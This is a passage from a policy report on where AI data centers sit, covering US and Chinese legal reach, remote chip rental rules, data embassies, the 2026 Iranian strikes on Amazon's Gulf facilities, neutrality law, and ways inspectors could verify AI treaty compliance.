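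They also estimate that the US government could claim some legal power over 76 percent of the world's computing capacity, counting the 54 percent located in the United States and 48 percent of the rest. Using the American share of AI investment gives 80 percent. The 54 percent comes from a survey of very large cloud data centers, which may not represent AI computing well, but the UN panel's figures for AI supercomputers give a similar total. If 75 percent of capacity is in the United States, and American companies run 56 percent of the 10 percent outside the United States and China, the total is about 81 percent.

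The main weakness is that 36 percent of the investment has no identified operator. If local companies run all of it, the American share is still 48 percent, but if it has the same mix of operators as the rest, the share is 75 percent. Investment is also only a rough measure of computing power, and many of the projects were still plans. The search was for "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, so it may have favored projects that governments and big firms had publicized.

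The data also miss some relevant cases. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Singapore isn't among them, although Amazon and Alibaba both run cloud services there. Even so, few countries seem to have hosted operators from both rivals in 2024. The UAE's easier terms for American companies will probably raise the American share further.

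### Two countries' laws on one server

A state can normally regulate what happens on its territory. International law also lets it regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, under the nationality principle. An American-owned data center in Ireland therefore falls under both Irish and American law, which usually don't conflict.

In December 2013, a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug case. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails, which it stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The US government answered that Microsoft's employees could retrieve the emails without leaving America, so the warrant didn't require a search abroad.

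Two lower-court judges agreed with the government, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed with Microsoft. Ireland told the courts that it would consider a request under its legal assistance treaty with the United States, which would have left the decision to Irish authorities. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. The next month Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data under their control wherever they store it. The government got a new warrant under the act, and the justices dismissed the case as moot.

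The CLOUD Act gives a few countries some protection. A provider can challenge an order if the customer isn't American and obeying would break the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign one. Without an agreement, a country can only hope that an American judge will consider its interests. A small state that hosts American operators would benefit from negotiating an agreement before a dispute arises.

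China also requires its companies to cooperate with government demands for data, wherever they store it. But a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, as Richardson and colleagues point out. Control also depends on whether the company cooperates and what the government can do to it if it refuses. Microsoft fought the US government for more than four years over one customer's emails. A Chinese cloud company would find it much harder to fight Beijing in public, so a host should probably expect Chinese operators to resist their government less.

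### Renting chips instead of buying them

Under the old American advice, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy, because the hardware stayed where it was. Officials treated software the same way. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that a company could let foreigners run a program on its American server as long as they couldn't download it or obtain its code or license key.

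The advice was reasonable in 2009, when few people rented computing power to do anything the US government wanted to prevent. It makes less sense for AI, because a company that rents enough chips for a few months can train a model, then copy it and run it elsewhere. The license requirement for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dates from November 2023, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). For the next three years, a Chinese company's office in Singapore needed permission to buy a single advanced chip but could rent thousands without it.

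Chinese companies used computing power outside China fairly openly. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data center in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought them after arranging for a Shanghai AI company, INF Tech, to use them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, talks on investor calls about leasing and building capacity outside China. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing power.

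ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips used remotely could provide a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Epoch AI attributes about the same share to smuggled chips at the end of 2025, but renting chips carried far less legal risk than smuggling them.

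American lawmakers acted first, with the Remote Access Security Act, which would apply only when the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). At the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described remote access as lawful. A week later, Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that the US government was reviewing how Chinese firms rent chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. By November 12, Chinese companies were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity overseas before they lost access to it (International Business Times, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas*, 2026). The Commerce Department announced its rule days later, without waiting for Congress.

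The department's November rule may be open to legal challenge. When senators introduced their version of the bill in December 2025, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) said that the Bureau of Industry and Security "has no authority to require a license" for remote access. The rule avoids regulating the rental directly, but an operator could argue that it does so indirectly, without permission from Congress. However, the export control law shields most of the department's decisions from ordinary court review.

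Renting below the November rule's threshold remains legal. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Strictly, it applies to the computing power that Chinese customers get, not to the size of the site, but it is low. At the Texas site's ratio of about two kilowatts per chip, 300 of the newer chips draw 0.6 megawatts, less than 1 percent of a 100-megawatt data center. The Jakarta chips would be several times over the limit.

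Chinese companies don't seem to expect many licenses. Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centers abroad.

Companies that have left China are harder to classify. The rule applies to customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Manus has its headquarters in Singapore, but its owners now include Tencent and other Chinese investors. A data center operator would have to find out who controls the company before renting it many chips. Singapore's government could make this easier by requiring companies to disclose their real owners to operators.

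### Data embassies

A host can also give up some of its own legal power over a data center, as Luxembourg agreed to do for Estonia in June 2017. Estonia runs much of its government online, and after large cyberattacks in 2007 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, it wanted copies of essential records in a safe place abroad. It now keeps backups of important databases, such as the population and land registers, in a state-owned data center in Luxembourg.

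Estonia's part of a data center in Luxembourg is called a data embassy. It isn't a diplomatic mission, but the agreement between the two countries gives it the main protections of one. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without permission, and its courts can't order a search or seizure of the equipment or data. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

Gulf states want to extend the use of foreign law to commercial computing on their soil. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers keep data in the country's data centers under their home country's law. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three options. A foreign government could have a data center for its own use, with immunities set by treaty. A company could run one under a foreign country's law if both governments agreed. A cloud provider in Saudi Arabia could store customers' data under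 the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved. In the UAE, the company G42 promotes a similar idea called "digital embassies".

These arrangements suit stored data. Estonia's backups need ordinary servers that it can buy from many suppliers, and the main legal threat to them in Luxembourg would come from Luxembourg itself. The arrangements would be less suitable for an AI facility serving both American and Chinese users. Even if Singapore promised never to enter the building in the earlier example, the American operator would still have to obey an order to cut off its Chinese customer, and the chips would still need a license.

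Immunity could even make that license harder to get. American officials want to know where chips are and who uses them, and they would be reluctant to approve thousands of them for a building that the host's police can't enter. An immune facility would need another inspector acceptable to the United States.

It is also unclear who would control a data embassy shared by the United States and China. Estonia's belongs to one government, which decides who may enter. The United States and China would hardly let each other make that decision, so the better model is an international organization with its own immunities, such as CERN. SESAME, a particle accelerator laboratory in Jordan, shows that this can work even between enemies, since its members include Iran and Israel. But American financial sanctions have made it hard for Iran to pay its contributions, and Jordan could not prevent that by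 protecting the laboratory from Jordanian police and courts.

A shared AI facility would face the same problem with every delivery of chips. In its founding treaty, the United States would need to promise to keep licensing the hardware, with limits on when it could stop, and China would need to promise not to punish Chinese companies for using the facility. A host can offer to draft the treaty and provide the site, but without both promises, the immunity it grants would do little for users from either country.

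## Where data centers are built, and whether neutrality protects them in war

A treaty can keep the host country's police out of a data center, but the building still needs electricity and cooling, and in a war it may need air defense. Developers have long chosen sites by comparing power, land, cable connections and laws. Since March 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, they have also had to consider whether an army might want to destroy a site.

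### What decides a site

A 100-megawatt data center running at full power uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs about $8.8 million a year. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a one-year delay would cost an American facility more than doubling its electricity price would.

Cooling adds to the electricity bill because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Engineers measure the overhead as power usage effectiveness, the total electricity a site uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Singapore has required new centers to have a ratio of 1.3 or lower. At 1.3, computers that draw 100 megawatts need another 30 for cooling and other equipment. Nearby cold air or water lowers the ratio. The Swiss supercomputing center, for example, uses water from deep in Lake Lugano. Abu Dhabi has to cool its chips through summer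 days above 40°C, and most of its fresh water comes from desalination plants.

Distance matters for some customers. A round trip to Jakarta takes a signal at least 9 milliseconds from Singapore and more than 60 from Abu Dhabi. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice the difference, but it might slow a payment system that exchanges dozens of messages per transaction. Cables also break, and damage in the Red Sea in September 2025 slowed Microsoft's cloud traffic through the Middle East.

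Laws can override the other factors that affect where data centers are built. The UAE's central bank, for example, requires banks to keep their main customer records in the country. Such rules guarantee business for local data centers, but they can discourage a bank from keeping a usable copy abroad.

| | Abu Dhabi | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | About 28°C | About 28°C | About 10°C in the main cities |
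| Main sources of electricity | Gas, nuclear, solar | Imported gas | Hydropower, nuclear |
| Electricity price for large users before the war | Lowest of the three | About twice Abu Dhabi's | At least twice Abu Dhabi's |
| Planned expansion | 5 gigawatts on one campus | At least 0.3 gigawatts nationwide (2024 plan) | No national target |
| International cables | Undersea, through the Gulf and Red Sea | More than 20 undersea | Overland, through neighboring countries |
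| American forces | Large air base | No permanent base, but ships and aircraft use its facilities | None |

The Abu Dhabi campus would cover an area equal to about 3.5 percent of Singapore's land. At full power it would use roughly three-quarters as much electricity as either Singapore or Switzerland. Neither country could host a site like that, even if both rivals wanted it to. Abu Dhabi is the only one of the three with room for the largest data centers, but it is also the only one within easy range of Iranian drones.

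### Singapore's limits, and the overflow into Malaysia

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when the existing ones were using about 7 percent of its electricity. It started again in 2022 with a small competition. It had only about 80 megawatts to award in 2023, but gave some to both American and Chinese companies. The four winning bidders were Equinix and Microsoft from the United States, GDS from China, and a partnership between Australia's AirTrunk and China's ByteDance.

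The government's 2024 plan promised at least 300 megawatts more. At the Texas site's two kilowatts per chip, that would power about 150,000 chips, compared with room for 2.5 million in Abu Dhabi.

Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021 and more than 1,000 by 2024, counting sites still planned or under construction. Land and power are cheaper there, and signals reach Singapore in under a millisecond, so customers barely notice the difference. But the servers are subject to Malaysian law and use Malaysian electricity and water. Johor has begun to ration data centers too, and said in late 2025 that it would stop approving the designs that use the most water.

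### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Before dawn the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Another drone came down near a third center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon confirmed the three incidents within two days and reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). People in the UAE lost access to banking and food delivery apps. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, it is unclear whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the data center or was aimed at something else.

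Amazon badly underestimated how long the repairs would take. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes its early forecast of "at least a day". Amazon also advised customers to restore their systems from remote backups, ideally in Europe.

On March 23, drone activity disrupted Amazon's service in Bahrain again, the company told The National. Amazon didn't say which site was affected or how badly, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

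On March 31, Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia (NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*). The next day, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, the telecom company that manages Amazon's systems there. Days later, Iran threatened the Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi.

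Amazon's service in Bahrain went completely offline in April. By April 30, Amazon had warned that repairs would take several months and had stopped billing customers in both countries (CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain*).

The fighting paused in the spring and resumed in July. On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. When TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared the next day, neither Amazon nor the American or Bahraini government had confirmed the attack. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report, later treated it as fact and mentioned satellite images of extensive damage. The attack probably happened, but earlier strikes could account for some of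 the damage in the images, and the service was already offline, so no new outage could confirm the attack.

Iran's stated reasons for attacking the data centers have varied. In March, state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In July, the Guards said they were retaliating for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, and targeting Amazon because it provided cloud services to American military intelligence.

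Outside analysts suspect economic and political motives. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that Iran wanted to hurt America's Gulf allies and use up their air defenses. Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) suggests that Iran may have wanted to unsettle the world economy and hit a symbol of US-Gulf cooperation.

American and Israeli forces also attacked data centers. The digital rights group SMEX cites reports of strikes on at least two in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

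On September 15, Amazon acknowledged that some of its customers' data was gone for good. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, sets out what the company had failed to restore:

- In Bahrain, it can't recover anything that customers stored only there. It promised its next update for early 2027.
- In the UAE, it can't recover anything that customers stored only in one of its three zones, or groups of data centers. It was still working on the other two zones and on equipment that all three share, and expected to report on restoring service "in the coming months".

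Amazon says most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. It hasn't disclosed how many customers lost data, or how much they lost.

### Why the backups failed

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. If a customer spreads its data over several zones, a fire or power failure in one shouldn't stop the service.

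This protection depends on the zones failing independently. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. But an enemy that wants to shut down the service has good reason to attack the backups too. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a war in which an enemy attacks every zone, the chance of losing all three is about one in a hundred.

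According to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026), the March 1 strikes seriously damaged two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE at once. Amazon's standard storage service spreads each file over at least three zones but is designed to survive the loss of only one. Amazon admitted that the damage in Bahrain also exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand."

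Amazon could have put the zones farther apart, but the service would have been slower. Its zones in a region are within about 100 kilometers of each other, so a bank can save a payment in two places before confirming it, with a delay of only about a millisecond. If the second copy were in Frankfurt, each confirmation would take at least 50 milliseconds longer. Customers therefore usually send distant copies after the confirmation, and can lose the last few seconds or minutes of work in a disaster. Distant copies also cost extra, and some customers evidently hadn't paid for them.

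A small state has less room to spread out its data centers. Bahrain and Singapore are each only about 50 kilometers across at their longest, so a weapon that could reach a data center in either country could also reach any backup site there. They need backups in a second country, like Estonia's in Luxembourg. Backups elsewhere are also useful in peacetime. A 2021 fire at a French data center took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

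Distant copies protect data much better than they protect computing power. A copy of a bank's records might fit on a few racks of ordinary servers, but a company with 10,000 AI chips in Abu Dhabi can't keep another 10,000 idle in Europe in case of war. If it lost those chips, it could resume training from a saved copy of its model only after finding others that weren't in use.

### Investors, insurers and underground sites

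The war has slowed the UAE's biggest AI project. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus but had signed no lease by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The long wait for chips may also have contributed to the delay, so the strikes aren't necessarily the main cause.

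Insurance has become expensive and sometimes unavailable. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were hesitating to go ahead and that some insurers weren't comfortable with certain risks. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so an owner has to buy separate cover or accept the risk. A Gulf government could offer to pay for war damage itself. That would give it an advantage over Singapore or Switzerland in attracting developers, but it would be expensive if Iran kept attacking.

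Developers can't do much to protect an ordinary data center from bombs. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centers are essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment. A Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a 100-megawatt AI data center costs billions.

Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is therefore considering underground data centers. Switzerland already has some in old military bunkers, but they are tiny by comparison and mostly store data. A 1-gigawatt cluster releases a gigawatt of heat, which equipment on the surface has to remove. An attacker who couldn't reach the chips could aim at that equipment or the power lines. The chips and data might survive, a much better outcome than in Bahrain, but the center would stop working. Underground storage for essential records seems a better investment than an underground campus.

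### What the law of neutrality requires

The main treaty on neutrality in land war, *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), calls neutral territory "inviolable". Countries at war may not move troops, weapons or supplies across it, and the neutral state must not let them.

The convention's rules on communications fit data centers surprisingly well. A country at war may not build a radio station or similar equipment on neutral territory to communicate with its forces. It also may not use such equipment that it installed there before the war if the equipment is purely military and isn't open for public messages. But the neutral state doesn't have to stop either side from using ordinary public or private telegraph and telephone networks. If it does restrict their use, it must treat both sides alike and make sure that private network owners do too.

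Suppose the United States and China went to war and Singapore stayed out. Under these rules, Singapore could let an American cloud company there keep operating if it served only banks and shops, and China would have to leave it alone. But Singapore would have to shut down a data center that the US Navy had built there to communicate with its ships.

The hardest case would be a commercial center that also rented computing power to the US Navy. Singapore could compare it to a telephone network and let it operate. But the operator would then have to offer the same service to the Chinese navy, which American law would forbid. To stay neutral, Singapore would probably have to make the company turn away both navies. The telephone comparison is also weak, since a center used to pick targets does more than carry messages. No court has decided how the 1907 rules apply to cloud computing.

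The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait all said they would stay out of the war and not let anyone use their territory to attack Iran. *The U.S.-Iran War* (Kudrin, 2026) reports that the UAE also ruled out logistical support. But when the US government later eased the UAE's access to chips, it praised the country's "key role" in the campaign. This is hard to reconcile with the UAE's earlier statements, unless its help began only after Iran had attacked.

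Redaelli and Bultrini (2026), in *Gulf States and Iran*, argue that formal neutrality was never realistic for countries with large American bases, because they would have had to close the bases and detain the troops. Kudrin notes that these countries never joined the 1907 convention, but many scholars think its rules bind every state as custom. Redaelli and Bultrini call the countries' actual position "non-belligerency", which means helping one side without joining the fight.

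Iran's lawful responses depend on how the Americans used the bases. In Redaelli and Bultrini's analysis, if the bases only supported the war, Iran could demand compensation from the host or suspend treaties with it, but not attack it. If the United States launched strikes from a base, Iran could attack that base. They add that attacks on other buildings in the country would be much harder to justify. A data center might arguably count as part of the operation if it ran the targeting for those strikes, but not if it only ran a bank's website.

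Lottaz goes further in *Gulf Limbo*, arguing that the Gulf states became co-belligerents by hosting bases from which the United States launched strikes. The more common view, as Redaelli and Bultrini present it, is that a country joins a war only when its own forces take part in the fighting. Belarus let Russia invade Ukraine from its territory in 2022, and an expert mission for the security organization OSCE concluded that this alone did not make Belarus a party to the war.

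This debate matters to Singapore because American warships use its port. In a war with the United States, China could make some of the arguments that Iran has made about the Gulf. Switzerland hosts no foreign forces and would have a much stronger claim to neutrality, but it would still have to monitor how foreign armies used its data centers.

### When a data center becomes a military target

The rules on which buildings an army may hit are separate from those on whether Iran could attack a country at all. A building is either a civilian object, which armies may not attack, or a military objective. It is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Calling a building "critical" or "essential" doesn't protect it if it meets both conditions, as another article in Just Security emphasizes.

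A data center that stores intelligence for an army at war, or runs the AI that helps it pick targets, would normally pass both tests. One that serves only shops and hospitals fails the first, even if its owner has large military contracts, because the tests apply to how the particular building is used. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that isn't sure must presume the building is civilian.

Just Security found no public evidence that any military used the Amazon data centers Iran hit in March. American rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American military premises, unless an official approves an exception. If no military was using the centers or about to use them, the attacks were illegal. Iran's first explanation weakens its case, because an attacker must establish what a building is used for before attacking it.

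If an army used a data center, most lawyers would treat the whole building as a target, including the servers of civilian customers. The attacker would still have to avoid excessive harm to civilians. In judging what is excessive, the United States and Israel don't count damage to the civilian parts of the building, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. Under either view, losing access to bank accounts for a few days doesn't count unless it leads to something like serious hunger. Data center staff are civilians, but UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* warns that they may lose their protection if they take a direct part in the fighting.

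A host may not know whether its data centers are doing military work. Israel's military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, which was not a party to the war in Gaza. Microsoft cut off the unit responsible in the fall of 2025. A country that wants its data centers to stay civilian could ban foreign military work from them or confine it to separate buildings. South Korea keeps its sensitive military data in a dedicated center, so civilian services were unaffected when North Korea attacked that center in 2017. A ban would cost a small host some business, but probably not much, because the United States prefers to keep such work at home.

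### Whether American computing made the Gulf a target

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames the attacks on the Gulf states' choice to side with the United States over China on AI, and on the United States' subsequent use of the resulting data centers for military operations. The evidence for the second claim is weak. The article cites reports that the American military used Anthropic's model Claude in the campaign and that Claude runs on Amazon's cloud. But Amazon has data centers all over the world, and the reports don't show that the military's work ran on those in the Gulf.

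The first claim has better support. Early in the war, the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, including some owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. G42 was one of only two non-American companies on a later target list, according to Responsible Statecraft. Iran thus threatened the Emirati company that had given up Huawei's equipment, but not Huawei. Iran says it also attacked Amazon in Bahrain again in July, when the service there had already been offline for months. The attack could have done little to the American military, so Iran probably chose Amazon in large part because it is American.

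But Iran hit many civilian sites that had nothing to do with computing. Kudrin lists airports, hotels, oil facilities, commercial ships and a desalination plant. Iran also attacked Kuwait, which has far less AI computing than the UAE. The Emirati presidential adviser Anwar Gargash told Iran, in a post that DW quotes, "Your war is not with your neighbors." Nothing in Iran's choice of targets suggests that the Gulf would have been spared if Amazon had never built data centers there.

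Each argument explains a different part of the attacks. The American bases and the short distance to Iran best explain why Iran attacked the Gulf states, while American ownership helps explain why it chose Amazon's buildings. Iran would probably still have attacked the UAE if the country had bought its servers from Huawei, but those servers might have been safer. Both countries where Amazon lost data host major American bases, so the strikes can't show whether American data centers would draw an attack on a country without such bases.

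## What inspectors at a neutral site could check

A country that hosts inspectors and records, but no large data centers, gives an enemy little reason to attack it. But the inspectors need something useful to check. The United States and China have no public agreement that limits the training of AI models, so verification researchers start from agreements the two might sign. Such an agreement could limit the size of training runs, control who holds chips, or set rules for how companies use finished models.

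The size of a training run is the number of operations (additions and multiplications) it takes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Four of them set ceilings on training, ranging from 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) to 10²⁷. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3.

The strictest ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI developers are not on track to make superintelligent AI safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together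 cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. Each country would list the chips in these clusters within 120 days, update the list at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

The draft gives third countries a small role. American and Chinese inspectors would work at the training sites, and both would have to approve each monitored run in writing. The governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body would coordinate the work and would need a headquarters. Hosting it is probably the best opportunity for a city like Geneva or Vienna.

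Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims that a verifier has to confirm:

- The declared work happened as described.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- The declared data centers did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large undeclared data centers.

A government that wants to cheat will lie about whatever is hardest to check. Even inspectors who could perfectly confirm the first three claims would still miss a secret data center.

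### Counting chips and visiting sites

Inspectors would begin by comparing each side's list of chips with the manufacturers' production and sales records. Very few companies make the essential parts, so few companies hold the records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It had matched only about 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Inspectors with legal access to company records could locate many more.

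Site visits need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start counting chips at declared sites and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Methods for checking chips remotely are less mature. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates guided video tours of data centers as relatively established, but calls location checks based on response times "novel".

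To find out what the chips are computing, inspectors need measurements, records or people.

### Power meters and network taps

A meter on a data center's power cable is cheap, and the operator can't change its readings with software, but energy is a poor measure of computation. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on its voltage, the number format and the values it multiplies, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the saved energy for hidden work, while the meter shows a normal total.

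Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work an operator could hide this way on Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. If every unknown favors the cheat, a meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. That is an upper limit, but the researchers did hide at least 41 percent with a schedule designed to match the expected energy use. With the tightest restrictions, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit falls to 5.9 percent.

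Network monitoring gives inspectors a record they can check later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device on every cable between a data center's computers and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the contents. The operator stores the data, and the verifier gets only the fingerprints. Later the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data in a secure facility, where both sides can check whether the declared work produces that data.

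Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because a passive glass splitter divides the light in the cable and gives both a copy of the signal. The operator can confirm that only fingerprints go to the verifier. The device also changes the timing and labels of data packets, where an operator could otherwise hide messages.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They designed it mainly for data centers that answer users' questions. The device would make it hard to send out the results of hidden work, but it wouldn't stop the work itself. Inspectors would still have to search the building for secret transmitters.

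A simpler option is to limit connection speeds. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the huge volumes of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing anyone's code, and the equipment would need only minor changes. But the limit would be too restrictive for a data center permitted to train large models.

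### Secure chips

A chip could also count its operations, sign the total with a secret key and block unapproved system software. This would give inspectors the most detailed information, but it is the furthest from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's built-in software.

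Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to reveal tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, and doesn't have to be impossible to break. This is a sensible standard if inspectors visit often, but it doesn't help much with hidden functions that a manufacturer builds in. China would have to trust records from chips that an American company designed, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

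Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined for private safety testing of a model. An inspector could use it to check whether a model follows rules on its use. Baker and colleagues expect a determined government could break current versions.

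### Interviews and inspectors inside companies

People may be the best source of evidence available now. Inspectors can interview engineers separately and compare their answers, and governments can reward whistleblowers. These methods can expose cheating of any kind, including secret data centers. How well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are, and nobody can measure either in advance.

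Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that human inspectors are enough for a slowdown, without new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and computing records, and AI systems would help them search the records. Choussat and Khoja think inspectors could even enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own.

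The drawback is lost secrecy, because the inspectors would see most of what the company knows. Choussat and Khoja respond that rival governments can already steal most of it. They may be right, but governments don't usually give access voluntarily to people they suspect of spying. The plan makes most sense in an emergency, when both governments fear the technology more than each other.

Most of these methods work equally well whoever runs them, so a third country often adds little.

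| Method | Ready now | Needs research | What a third country adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip lists | Declarations, sales records | Reliable checks from a distance | A place to keep and compare the lists |
| Site visits | Counting chips, cameras | Little | Inspectors whom neither rival employs |
| Power meters | Spotting large clusters | Measuring computation accurately | Almost nothing |
| Network monitoring | Speed limits, with minor changes to equipment | Taps that fingerprint all traffic | A place to test the equipment |
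| Secure chips | Early versions that governments could probably break | Chips both sides can trust | Almost nothing, unless it makes chips |
| Re-running declared work | No facility that both sides trust | Secure computers, exact repetition | An arbiter when results differ |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Better ways to detect lies | A safe place to talk, or to live afterwards |

### A neutral office for records and inspectors

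The cheapest design is an office that keeps the chip lists, sends out inspectors and publishes their findings. It would hold no models and few computers. Its biggest secret would be the locations of each side's data centers, which Baker and colleagues consider much less sensitive than the models. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

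The host could still try to spy on the office, or a rival could bribe the staff. To limit the damage, each government could give the office only a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list. When inspectors chose a site, the government would reveal the part of the list covering that site, and the inspectors could confirm that nobody had changed it since the deadline. If the host seized the office, both governments would still have copies of their own lists.

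A neutral office would be most useful for starting inspections that neither government wants to request. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states rarely demand a surprise inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector, so they want unusual data to trigger inspections automatically. In the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the two-member council approves surprise inspections by consensus, which seems to let the accused country block them. An office that could start an inspection on its own after a suspicious power reading would avoid this problem, but only if both governments gave up the right to stop it.

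Such an office would help with chip lists and site visits, but it couldn't tell whether a company had honestly described a training run.

### A neutral laboratory that re-runs samples

A laboratory can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The operator divides the run into segments and saves the model's state at the start of each. The verifier picks some segments at random, and the laboratory runs them again from the saved state, using the declared code and data. If the result doesn't match, the declaration was wrong.

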